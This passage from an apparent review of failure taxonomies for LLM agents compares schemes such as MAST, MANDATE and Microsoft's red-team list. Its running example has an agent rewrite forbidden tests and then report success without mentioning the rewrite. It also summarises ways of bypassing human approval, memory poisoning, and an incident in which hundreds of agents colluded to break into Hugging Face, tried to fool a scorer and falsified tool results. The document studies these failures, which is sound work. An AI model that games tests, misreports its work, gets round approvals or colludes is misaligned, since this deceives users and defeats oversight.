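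It is also unclear whether steps 4 and 5 should be labelled. *Aegis* (2025), a taxonomy of failures between agents and their environments, excludes errors that an agent corrects by itself and that don't affect the outcome. Both calls would be excluded, since the agent fixed the path at step 6. That rule suits an investigation into why runs fail, but a team trying to cut the cost of its agents would want to label these calls, because repeated calls cost money even when they do no other harm.

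None of the taxonomies has a category that fits step 8 well. Their categories mostly cover reasons an agent did not complete its task, and by step 8 the agent has already failed.

### Whether the design or the model is at fault

Cemri and colleagues use MAST to argue that many failures of multi-agent systems come from how the systems are organised, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures. They support this with the failures they found, the effects of changing a system while keeping its model, and an analogy to human organisations.

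The system design group is the largest of the three, but its size is weak evidence that design is to blame, because the group's name already attributes its failures to design. Cemri and colleagues list the system's design, the user's prompt and the limits of the model as possible causes of two of its modes, disobeying the task and disobeying a role. They also say they looked for patterns that better design, coordination or verification could improve, so their list will naturally contain many such failures.

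The choice of headings can affect who or what seems responsible for a failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a later taxonomy that draws partly on MAST, groups ten failure modes by where they appear: in the agent's reasoning, in the control of its steps, or in its actions. It puts failing to follow instructions under reasoning and looping over a step under control. The failures are much the same as in MAST, but the taxonomy has no "system design" heading, which in MAST seemed to indicate who or what was responsible.

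Changing the design while keeping the same model is a much better test, and the results show that design clearly affects both how often these systems fail and in what ways. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the design and inter-agent groups, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Changes to ChatDev's prompts and workflow also raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points with the same model.

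The same kind of test shows that the model matters too. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the design was the same. Cemri and colleagues also ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the smaller, older CodeLlama-7B. They present the results as a comparison of models, but because both the model and the system vary, the results also allow a rough comparison of the two influences. Each column covers 100 runs:

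| Failure labels | ChatDev, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 97 | 3 | 76 |
| Task derailment | 9 | 76 | 0 | 57 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 25 | 47 | 26 |
| All 14 modes | 293 | 801 | 213 | 580 |

Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen removed about 63% of the failure labels in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT removed about 27% with either model. The model mattered more in this comparison, but the system might have mattered more if the two models had been similar or the two systems very different.

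The separate rows are more informative than the totals. Task derailment depended mostly on the model. Unawareness of termination conditions depended on both the model and the system's design. ChatDev had the problem with either model, while MetaGPT largely avoided it with the stronger one. Premature termination in MetaGPT became more common with the stronger model. Permanently labelling any of these modes "design" or "model" would be misleading.

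Cemri and colleagues also tested a redesign of AG2, replacing its two agents with a specialised problem solver, coder and verifier. On 200 mathematical exercises, repeated six times, accuracy with GPT-4 went from 84.75% to 85.5%, a difference that could be chance. With GPT-4o it rose from 84.25% to 88.83%, which was statistically significant.

A single trace is rarely enough to tell which of these explanations is right. When the researchers asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When they explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, it used one again and introduced new errors. They attribute this to the way ChatDev interprets specifications, but the trace would look much the same if the model had ignored the instruction. The researchers could have tested this by giving the second request to GPT-4o on its own. If GPT-4o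 had followed it, the system around the model would be the more likely cause.

Step 7 of the example run has the same ambiguity, because either a better model or a lock on the test files could have prevented the edit.

The analogy with organisations makes the conjecture plausible, since capable people can still fail badly in a poorly organised group. But the traces are a poor test of the conjecture because their agents were not very capable by current standards. They ran on models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none newer than early 2025. The programming tasks were also deliberately easy, including tic-tac-toe and Sudoku. A stronger model might recognise that it had finished a Sudoku program even in a badly organised team.

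Newer evidence gives more weight to reasoning. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) classified critical errors, the ones that matter most to a run's failure, by the phase in which they arose. Reasoning accounted for 60.7% and planning for 14.8% on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, compared with 57.1% and 15.6% on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. These results don't refute Cemri and colleagues, because knowing the phase in which an error arose isn't enough to tell what would have prevented it. For example, an agent may reason badly because the harness left an essential message out of its prompt.

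The evidence supports the claim that design matters and that a team can often improve a system without waiting for a better model, but it doesn't show which of MAST's failures better models will fix. Finding out would require running the same systems on the same tasks with current models and seeing which failures remain. ChatDev's difficulty stopping at the right time would be worth tracking, since it was almost as common with Qwen as with the much weaker CodeLlama.

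## Symptom, origin and responsibility

MAST, TRAIL and AgentErrorTaxonomy group the same steps of the example run differently, partly because a label may describe a symptom, its cause, or who should have prevented it. Engineers had terms to distinguish symptoms from causes long before language-model agents existed.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error and active once it does. An error is latent until something detects it.

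In the example run, the outdated note is a fault. It lay dormant from the day it stopped being true until step 2, when the agent read it and mistook another module for the parser. That false belief is the error, and at step 3 it spread into the code. Nothing detected it until two tests failed at step 6. The failure reached the user at step 8, when the agent reported success even though the parser still rejects two-digit years.

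Many errors never cause a failure. A spare component may make up for them, the system may never need the affected part of its state, or something may overwrite that part. The bad path at step 4 is one such error. The tool reported it, the agent replaced it at step 6, and it never affected the user.

Avizienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that come with a warning to the user from failures that don't. The failing tests would have warned the user, but in step 7 the agent rewrote them, which removed the warning and left the defect in place.

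Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where an observer draws the boundary of the system. Laprie's slides for *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* show a repeating chain in which one system's failure causes a fault in the next. The agent's memory fails when it returns a false location, and that false location is a fault for the model that receives it. The misleading report is in turn a fault in the user's project, where it will remain dormant until somebody relies on the rewritten tests.

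A fault outside a system can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the outside one take effect. The error at step 2 required both faults. The outside fault was the note, which nobody had updated, and the vulnerability was that nothing made the model check the file.

### One symptom, several repairs

Wrong edits, like failed tool calls, can look alike but need different repairs. An agent may edit the wrong file because it relied on an outdated note or because a search tool cut off its list of results. A taxonomy that listed only symptoms would put both errors in the same category. If it listed only causes, the annotator would have to guess whenever the trace did not reveal the cause. If the taxonomy has separate dimensions for symptom and cause, the annotator can record the symptom, which is usually clear, and leave the cause unspecified.

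In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) label each case by the type of fault, the symptom that developers saw and the root cause. They collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source projects and sampled 385, of which 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. Their taxonomy has 34 types of fault, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. In one case, the symptom was an error when installing the agent framework crewAI on Windows, the fault was in the framework's list of required software, and the root cause was that one required library did not support Windows.

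The most common symptom was data that a program could not read or accept, with 80 cases. The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data format that one component produced and the format that the next one expected, with 101 cases. (The published counts add up to 352 for symptoms and 361 for causes, not 385.)

Shah and colleagues then measured how well a symptom predicts its cause. For a symptom X and a cause Y, the confidence of the rule "X, therefore Y" is the share of cases with X that also have Y:

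confidence(X → Y) = cases with both X and Y ÷ cases with X

Of the 28 installation errors, 26 came from changes in outside software, a confidence of 93%, so a separate label for the cause adds little for that symptom. The figure may be high partly because "installation error" and "outside software changed" nearly describe the same problem. Of the 24 cases of odd agent behaviour, such as repeating steps or losing track of the conversation, only 12 came from the most common cause, the difficulty of keeping the agent's state consistent. That cause accounts for 14% of cases overall, so the symptom is a useful clue, but a developer who relied on it would look in the wrong place half the time.

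In a survey, 145 developers rated the practical relevance of each of the 34 fault types on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.97, and 83.8% said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. This is reasonable evidence that the fault types are familiar, but weaker evidence for separating faults, symptoms and causes, because the developers rated only the fault types and did not use the scheme to diagnose anything.

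One developer also asked for a category for output that is well formed but logically wrong, which matters for the example run. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports success although its checks failed. Such behaviour may be rare in their sample because they selected closed reports and completed code changes, which favours defects that somebody could fix in a framework's code.

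### An agent's fault or an outside fault

Besides the stage and the capability, Li and colleagues label each failure with one of 65 types and record whether it came from the agent, its surroundings or both. They applied the scheme to their 1,196 GitHub episodes and to 397 records from research papers.

Their example of a repeated tool call shows why the source needs its own label. If the agent keeps retrying and ignores the error message, the source is the agent, and the repair is to limit retries or improve the recovery logic. If the agent sends a valid request to a service that has changed or is down, the user sees the same failing call, but the source is outside the agent. The repair is to monitor the service and check which version of its interface the agent is using. Step 5 of the example run is an agent fault, because the test tool worked.

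A failure can come from both the agent and its environment, as when a service is down and the agent keeps calling it for an hour. Li and colleagues label such cases as mixed, but only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes have that label. Their method probably keeps the number low, because they split records into single faults before labelling, which would tend to separate the outage from the agent's poor response.

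They also checked whether the source of a failure predicts where developers fix it. Among 50 GitHub episodes from the largest group, failures in taking actions during execution, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of these 17 faults came from outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten there. The other seven came from the agent, and developers fixed four in the agent and three through configuration, the framework or documentation. The numbers are small, and the test is partly circular, because the GitHub records often included the fix and annotators could use it to decide on the source.

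Failures in research papers and on GitHub turned out to be very different:

| Label | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Stage: execution | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Stage: strategy and breaking down the task | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Capability: taking actions | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| Capability: reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Capability: self-regulation | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Type: failure of an outside service or tool | 2.8% | 26.3% |
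| Type: planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |

The two collections record what people chose to report, and poor plans are harder to notice than broken calls, so Li and colleagues warn against concluding that researchers worry about planning while real agents fail at using tools. The gap at the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when they reweighted the projects or left out the ten largest, so a few projects did not cause it. These checks cannot distinguish unreported failures from ones that did not happen. A team deciding what to repair first would do better to label its own traces than to rely on either collection.

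### Finding the decisive step

Source and capability still leave open when the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this into a precise question. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now correct the mistake that agent i made at step t, and call the altered run τ′. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

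Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

If several mistakes are decisive, the rule picks the earliest.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can find this step. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm designed most of the systems, and the runs of those systems had at most ten steps. The other runs came from Magentic-One, which people designed, and some had more than 100 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussion.

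GPT-4o then used three methods: reading the whole log at once, judging one step after another, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing, which would be right 11.6% of the time when averaged in the same way.

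The score for agents is easier to raise than the score for steps, because a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports one test on the Magentic-One runs in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. Naming the agent would not help when there is only one, as in the example run.

Later work has improved on these figures. *ReCast* (2026) repeats the step-by-step method with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model draw a graph of which steps depend on which, then estimate how correcting each candidate would change the result. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along such dependencies. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step:

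| Method | Systems designed by an algorithm | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o, told the right answer to the task | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna (*ReCast*) | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| DCFA, best of six models for each column | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| *FALAT*, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. DCFA, for example, uses the task's correct answer, which a developer has during testing but usually not in live use. Even so, the best methods are now well above chance, but still miss the labelled step in about seven of ten long runs. A near miss can be useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway. On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time when it read the whole log.

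Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as the answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers.

### Testing the first mistake

The rule that picks the earliest decisive mistake is close to the everyday idea that the first mistake is the cause. The example run has five candidates:

| Mistake | Would the run have succeeded had this step been right? |
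|---|---|
| Trusts the outdated note (step 2) | Probably, if the edit itself was sound |
| Calls the test tool with a bad path (step 4) | No |
| Repeats the call (step 5) | No |
| Rewrites the tests (step 7) | Yes, if the right action was to resume the search for the parser |
| Leaves the rewrite out of the report (step 8) | No, but the user would have known about it |

The question rules out steps 4 and 5, which a reader who only counted mistakes might have blamed, but leaves both step 2 and step 7 as candidates. If the agent had had the right location at step 2, it would have edited the parser, and the tests would probably have passed. We can't be certain, because the edit never ran inside the parser and could have contained another mistake.

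For step 7, the answer depends on what "right" means. Resuming the search could still have completed the task, while stopping to report the failed tests would have been good behaviour but left the task undone. The trace contains only what the agent did, so the annotator has to decide what the better action would have been.

The definition has a similar problem with the steps after the corrected one. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions change "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes nearly every early mistake decisive, because the imagined agent makes no further mistakes. Keeping the later actions unchanged would be no better, because an agent that saw all the tests pass would have no reason to rewrite the tests. The more natural test is to correct the step and let the same agent continue, as Jaineet Shah (2026) does in *Causal Agent Replay*, repeating this several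 times because the agent's choices vary. The experts who labelled Who&When worked from the logs and had to imagine how the corrected run would have gone.

Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a later mistake mattered more than the first. Three agents were trying to find a missing character in a short program. At step 8, the agent that browsed the web returned incomplete definitions of the program's commands, and at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them. At step 12, a third agent invented a solution from the incomplete information. Wang and colleagues estimated that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not been enough, and that correcting step 12 would have helped most. Missing information can still turn up later in a run, but the other agents have little reason to question a confident invention. The estimates came from a language model, without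 rerunning the agents, so the case illustrates the point but does not prove it.

Picking the earliest decisive mistake is therefore a convention, and in the example run it would leave the rewritten tests out of the diagnosis. The convention also assumes that somebody noticed a failure. A grader that ran the rewritten tests would record a success, so Z(τ) would be 0 and no step would count as decisive.

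### How a failure develops

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each failed run rather than a single step: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovers (lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. The study tested command-line coding agents, using seven models and three harnesses on 89 tasks. Of 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run.

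The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Although the medians for the error and lock-in are about five steps apart, the median gap between them within a single run was one step, because many runs locked in immediately while 239 stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent was building a website in the wrong folder, and it discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project's version history.

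These runs are also good evidence against automatically blaming a failure on the first mistake. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Task difficulty may explain part of that difference, since error messages may be harder to act on when the task is hard.

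Zhao and colleagues classify the decisive errors by what triggered them. The most common type, at 30.7%, is acting on an unverified assumption, which fits step 2 of the example run. It belongs to a group of errors in which the agent had the necessary information but misused it, such as by ignoring a stated requirement or misreading output. That group accounts for 57.9% of decisive errors, while missing knowledge or skill accounts for 32.8%. The boundary between the two groups is debatable, because checking an assumption before acting on it is arguably a skill too.

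Unlike in the typical run, the agent in the example run had a warning before lock-in. The decisive error came at step 2, and the first relevant sign came at step 6, when the tests failed. Lock-in came at step 7 because the agent removed the warning.

Zhao and colleagues found faked evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those runs, the faking began at or after lock-in, so they conclude that it is a response to an unrecoverable failure and not a cause. The example run is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, because lock-in means only that no recovery followed. An agent that could still have recovered but faked a result instead would receive the same labels, even though the faking ended its chance of recovery.

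### Failures that begin with an omission

Some failures have no wrong step because the agent's mistake was to leave something out. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair security weaknesses in software in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*. Among 3,684 repairs, they confirmed 95 silent failures, in which the repaired code passes the available checks but is still unsafe. In 73 of these, the weakness was already in the file the agent received, so no edit had introduced it.

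They define the origin as the earliest point at which the run departs from the aim of making the code secure. A language model scored the security reasoning at each point without access to what came later, and they then used a fixed rule to choose the origin. In 51 cases, the agent had passed over a security requirement when it could have addressed it. In 37, it had settled on an inadequate defence. The origin lay in the code change itself in only five cases, and the method found no origin for the other two.

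The origin came before the unsafe code in 14 of the 19 cases where the agent had introduced the weakness. The other five runs consisted of a single message, so there was no earlier point to choose. The rule did not allow an origin after the edit, so these counts are weak evidence that bad decisions precede bad edits.

The more useful result is that the models identified the type of origin more consistently than the exact point. When the same model scored a sample of runs three times, it gave the same type in 96% of the runs where it found an origin each time, and the same point in 88%. A second model agreed with the first on the type in 92% of cases and on the point in 78%. No person checked the origins, so the models could both be wrong. But the difference makes sense for omissions, because an agent that never considers a requirement fails to consider it at every step. In the example run,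 the agent could have checked the module when it made its plan, when it read the note or just before the edit. An annotator can record "did not check an assumption" with some confidence but should treat the step number as approximate.

### From cause to responsibility

An event can pass the counterfactual test without being a mistake. If a developer moved the parser after the agent wrote its note, the run would probably have succeeded without the move, but moving code is ordinary work and nobody would list it as the fault. Whether to blame the model or the memory is a judgement about which should have detected the change, which is presumably why Avizienis and colleagues included the word "adjudged" in their definition of a fault.

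Li and colleagues hold the agent responsible for behaviour it could have avoided and its surroundings responsible for conditions outside its direct control. They label responsibility as mixed when both contributed materially. By this rule, steps 2 and 3 are mixed, because the note was false and the agent could have opened the module. Step 7 is the agent's responsibility, and it is easier to judge because the user had said in advance what the agent must not do, whereas nobody had said whether it should trust its notes.

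## Conduct, harm and broken expectations

The user in the example run could have complained about the edited test files even if the agent had also repaired the parser. Whether an agent completed its task and whether it behaved acceptably are separate dimensions. For the example run, they give four possibilities:

| | Obeyed the instruction and reported honestly | Broke the instruction or misled the user |
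|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | Repairs the parser and says so | Rewrites the tests and reports success (steps 7 and 8) |
| **Tests fail** | Stops at step 6 and reports the two failures | Rewrites the tests, which still fail, and claims success anyway |

A pass rate depends only on the row, so a run in which the agent rewrites the tests scores higher than one in which it honestly reports failure. If the grader kept the original tests, the example run would move to the lower row, but the agent's conduct would be the same.

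### Failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built a taxonomy of conduct from users' complaints. They define a delegation failure as an agent departing from its user's expectations of how it should carry out a task, so an agent that simply can't solve a programming problem doesn't count. They cite a study by Pochampally and others that found people often regret delegating when an agent exceeds its authority, even if the task succeeds.

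They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site, and drew up their first categories from 120 posts that described failures. GPT-5.1 then searched larger samples for missing categories, which added six. The finished taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. GPT-5.1 found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts, divided as follows:

| Group | What the agent does | Share |
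|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Misstates its actions (10.3%), its surroundings (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Goes beyond the task (7.5%), takes a consequential action without asking (4.2%), gets round a security control (1.3%), asks when it should proceed (1.2%), leaves its assigned role (0.8%), or exceeds its authority in delegating to other agents (0.6%) | 15.7% |
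| Social norm violation | Sounds too certain (3.6%), gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flatters or apologises too much (1.3%), or overrates its own work (0.5%) | 6.8% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Achieves apparent success without meeting the user's aim | 1.9% |
| Adherence failure | Ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%), departs from the expected course (11.5%), makes an unsuitable plan (1.8%), or fails to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) | 26.8% |
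| Termination and resource failure | Keeps running without progress (15.4%), uses too many resources (9.1%), or stops too early (4.5%) | 29.0% |
| Exposure of information | Discloses information beyond authorised limits | 2.5% |

Step 7 of the example run fits two categories, ignoring an instruction and deceptive optimisation. One Reddit user described a similar case in which an agent that had to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped. Step 8 fits "misstates its actions" better than it fits anything in MAST, though agents in that category typically claim something they never did, and this one left something out. A user would probably not mention the outdated note in a complaint, because they would see the wrong edit but not the note that led to it.

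The shares don't measure how often these failures happen. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and Mittal and colleagues set their classifier to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. They also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios for five categories and said whether they had met that kind of failure. The ranking of categories in the survey barely correlated with the ranking on Reddit. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had met it, but none of the 73 mentioned it when asked to recall a failure without prompting.

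Respondents also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Getting round a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and only five of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only imagined it did. Some of those who only imagined a failure may also have experienced it without noticing.

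The groups help in choosing a remedy. Users who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing their instructions. But for boundary failures they tended to suggest tighter permissions, and for misrepresentation they suggested checking the work by hand.

### Errors inside successful runs

A run can also contain errors that break no instruction and don't prevent success. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) calls these implicit failures. Agents correct them, bypass them or carry them forward, and they don't decide the outcome on their own. The bad path at step 4 is an example. *Aegis* would leave it out because the agent recovered, while *MASIF* records both the error and the recovery.

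Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,828 multi-agent traces for implicit failures. More than half of the traces came from the MAST collection. It found at least one implicit failure in 54.3% of the 258 successful runs and 75.2% of the 1,570 failed ones. The gap is partly due to which systems supplied the runs, since HyperAgent contributed 223 failed runs, which had many errors, and no successful ones.

The taxonomy has eight types of error: failed tool use (24.5%), wrong action (23.0%), unnecessary action (16.4%), hallucination (15.3%), incomplete action (9.1%), reasoning error (8.6%), misunderstanding (2.8%) and malformed output (0.2%). A second dimension records what happened after each error. The same agent corrected 20.3% of the errors and worked round another 14.3%. A managing agent redirected the work in 9.8% of cases, and another agent repaired the error in 1.4%. In 17.6%, the error carried forward.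 The remaining 36.6% form a mixed group called "trivial", which includes mechanical retries and lucky coincidences. Developers can use the second dimension to tell whether a system recovers from its errors or survives them by chance.

Huang, Narechania and Sinha also replayed failed runs from the point of an error, once unchanged and once with the step corrected. In four of seven set-ups, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more runs than the unchanged replay. In the other three, it had no clear benefit. The rescues don't fit the definition well, because Zhang and colleagues' rule would count those errors as decisive. Gemini wrote the corrections, which may partly explain the size of the gains. Three of those four set-ups used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where a correction could easily supply much of the answer.

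Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, judge the whole route instead of single errors. They studied 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 programming tasks. For each task, they merged other successful runs into a branching map of routes known to work, then gave each run a score:

q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O

Each term ranges from 0 to 100. C is how much of the best-matching route the run covers, and H is coherence, which falls when the agent backtracks or retries blindly. S is the share of the route's stages, such as exploring, editing and checking, that the run includes. W and A measure how closely the order of the run's stages and steps, respectively, matches the map. O is 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A successful run that scores below 47 is a "lucky pass". Passing adds 10 points, so such a run got fewer than 37 of the other 90.

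By this measure, 10.7% of the successful runs were lucky, with rates from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another. The label is uncertain because an original but sound solution could score badly if few other runs resemble it, and a low score alone doesn't prove that the agent would fail on a slightly different task. The score also doesn't take the user's instructions into account. If a grader accepted rewritten tests and several agents passed by rewriting them, the rewriting would count as part of a route known to work.

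Users can miss failures too. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof sort these invisible failures into eight patterns. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly. In the "confidence trap", the user accepts the model's confident but wrong answer, and in the "silent mismatch", the model gives a plausible answer to a request the user didn't mean. The others are the drift, the death spiral, the contradiction unravel, the partial recovery and the mystery failure.

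The report at step 8 is a confidence trap. The 79% probably overstates how often users are fooled, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and had no chance to object. In longer conversations the share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the requests to newer models, which failed less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. Those requests were all single messages, so the test could not show whether users would have noticed the failures.

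### Safety, security and novelty

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, based its taxonomy on harm rather than complaints. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published by Bryan, Severi and colleagues in April 2025, classifies 27 failure modes along two dimensions. The first separates security failures, which compromise the agent system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The second separates novel failures, which occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

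| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 4 modes, including unfair allocation among users and loss of an organisation's knowledge | 6 modes, including impersonation of an agent and manipulation of the flow between agents |
| **Existing** | 7 modes, including hallucination and misinterpreted instructions | 10 modes, including poisoned memory, instructions hidden in outside content, and bypassed human approval |

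Novelty helps a team that already tests chatbots decide what tests to add. It doesn't help anyone label a trace, because it depends on the history of the field rather than on what happened in the run.

Poisoned memory resembles the outdated note in that the agent trusts a false record. In Microsoft's case study, an email assistant stores commands that an attacker hid in a harmless-looking email, then acts on them later. Microsoft recommends requiring outside validation of every memory update. That could stop a planted note but not one that was true when the agent wrote it, so the two need separate categories even though they look alike in a trace.

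After a year of testing working systems, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, added seven modes:

- supply-chain compromise, in which a plug-in or template from elsewhere carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's aim
- trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have
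- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a session by misleading material introduced early on
- abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools
- disclosure of the system's tools, prompts or approval rules

This was partly because the technology had spread. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, had 512 known vulnerabilities soon after its launch in January 2026. But the 2025 list already included the weakness that testers exploited most consistently, which was that human approval could be bypassed. Testers wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that did not clearly need review. An annotator who labelled each step separately would miss the second method.

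The additions mostly concern attackers, as expected from testers whose job is to attack. A year of observing agents that were not under attack might have produced a different list.

### Cause, event and impact

Microsoft's failure modes describe different stages of a causal chain. Incorrect permissions are a condition, memory poisoning is an attack, and resource exhaustion is a result. Bryan and colleagues list eight effects separately, including loss of trust and harm to the user, but they still group causes and events together.

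The scheme for risk registers in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* separates cause, event and impact. The cause is the weakness, failed control or outside trigger that starts the sequence. The event is the agent's observable act or omission, and the impact is the consequence for the business.

Suppose an attacker plants false information in a support database, and the agent starts recommending a competitor's product. The cause is poisoned memory, the event is incorrect guidance to customers, and the impact includes lost revenue. If an outdated record had led to the same advice, only the cause would differ. The firm could therefore total its losses from bad advice across all causes, while its engineers dealt with each cause separately.

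Because each incident gets only one primary event, a firm classifying the example run would have to choose between the forbidden edit at step 7 and the misleading report at step 8. If it chose the edit, readers of its totals would not learn that agents also mislead users.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached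 their answers, and looked for ways to fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

None of the schemes describes this well:

| Scheme | Closest label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Disobeys task specification | The cooperation; its inter-agent group covers agents that work together badly |
| MANDATE | Gets round a security control; deceptive optimisation | The victim, who was not the user |
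| Microsoft | Excessive agency or insufficient isolation, with an impact outside the intended environment | That the agents began the attack themselves |
| Cause, event and impact | Autonomous policy violation | The event as Hugging Face would record it, an attack from outside |

Under the register's rule, the last label depends on whether the system is taken to be one agent or all 1,200. No outsider manipulated the agents as a group, so for OpenAI the event is a policy violation. But an agent that joined after reading another agent's message was, in a sense, redirected from outside.

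Labelling each run separately would also miss much of what happened. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Someone who read one of these runs alone might mistake it for a clumsy attempt at the task. A taxonomy would need a unit larger than a single run to describe this behaviour.

The traces were also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

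### Whether to label intent

One reason to label intent is that the remedy may depend on it. If the agent at step 7 misread the instruction, a clearer prompt might be enough. If it understood the instruction and wanted the tests to pass anyway, it might find another way to fake success once the test files were locked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

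OpenAI's own report on the attack gives some support to this view. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible (quoted in Reece, 2026). Closing the route they used would not make them less persistent. Researchers likewise told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

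One objection to labelling motives is that a trace contains only behaviour and stated reasons. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. METR later concluded that the break-in was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked. An annotator who had recorded "stole answers" as the motive would have had to change that label, but "broke into an outside system" would still be correct.

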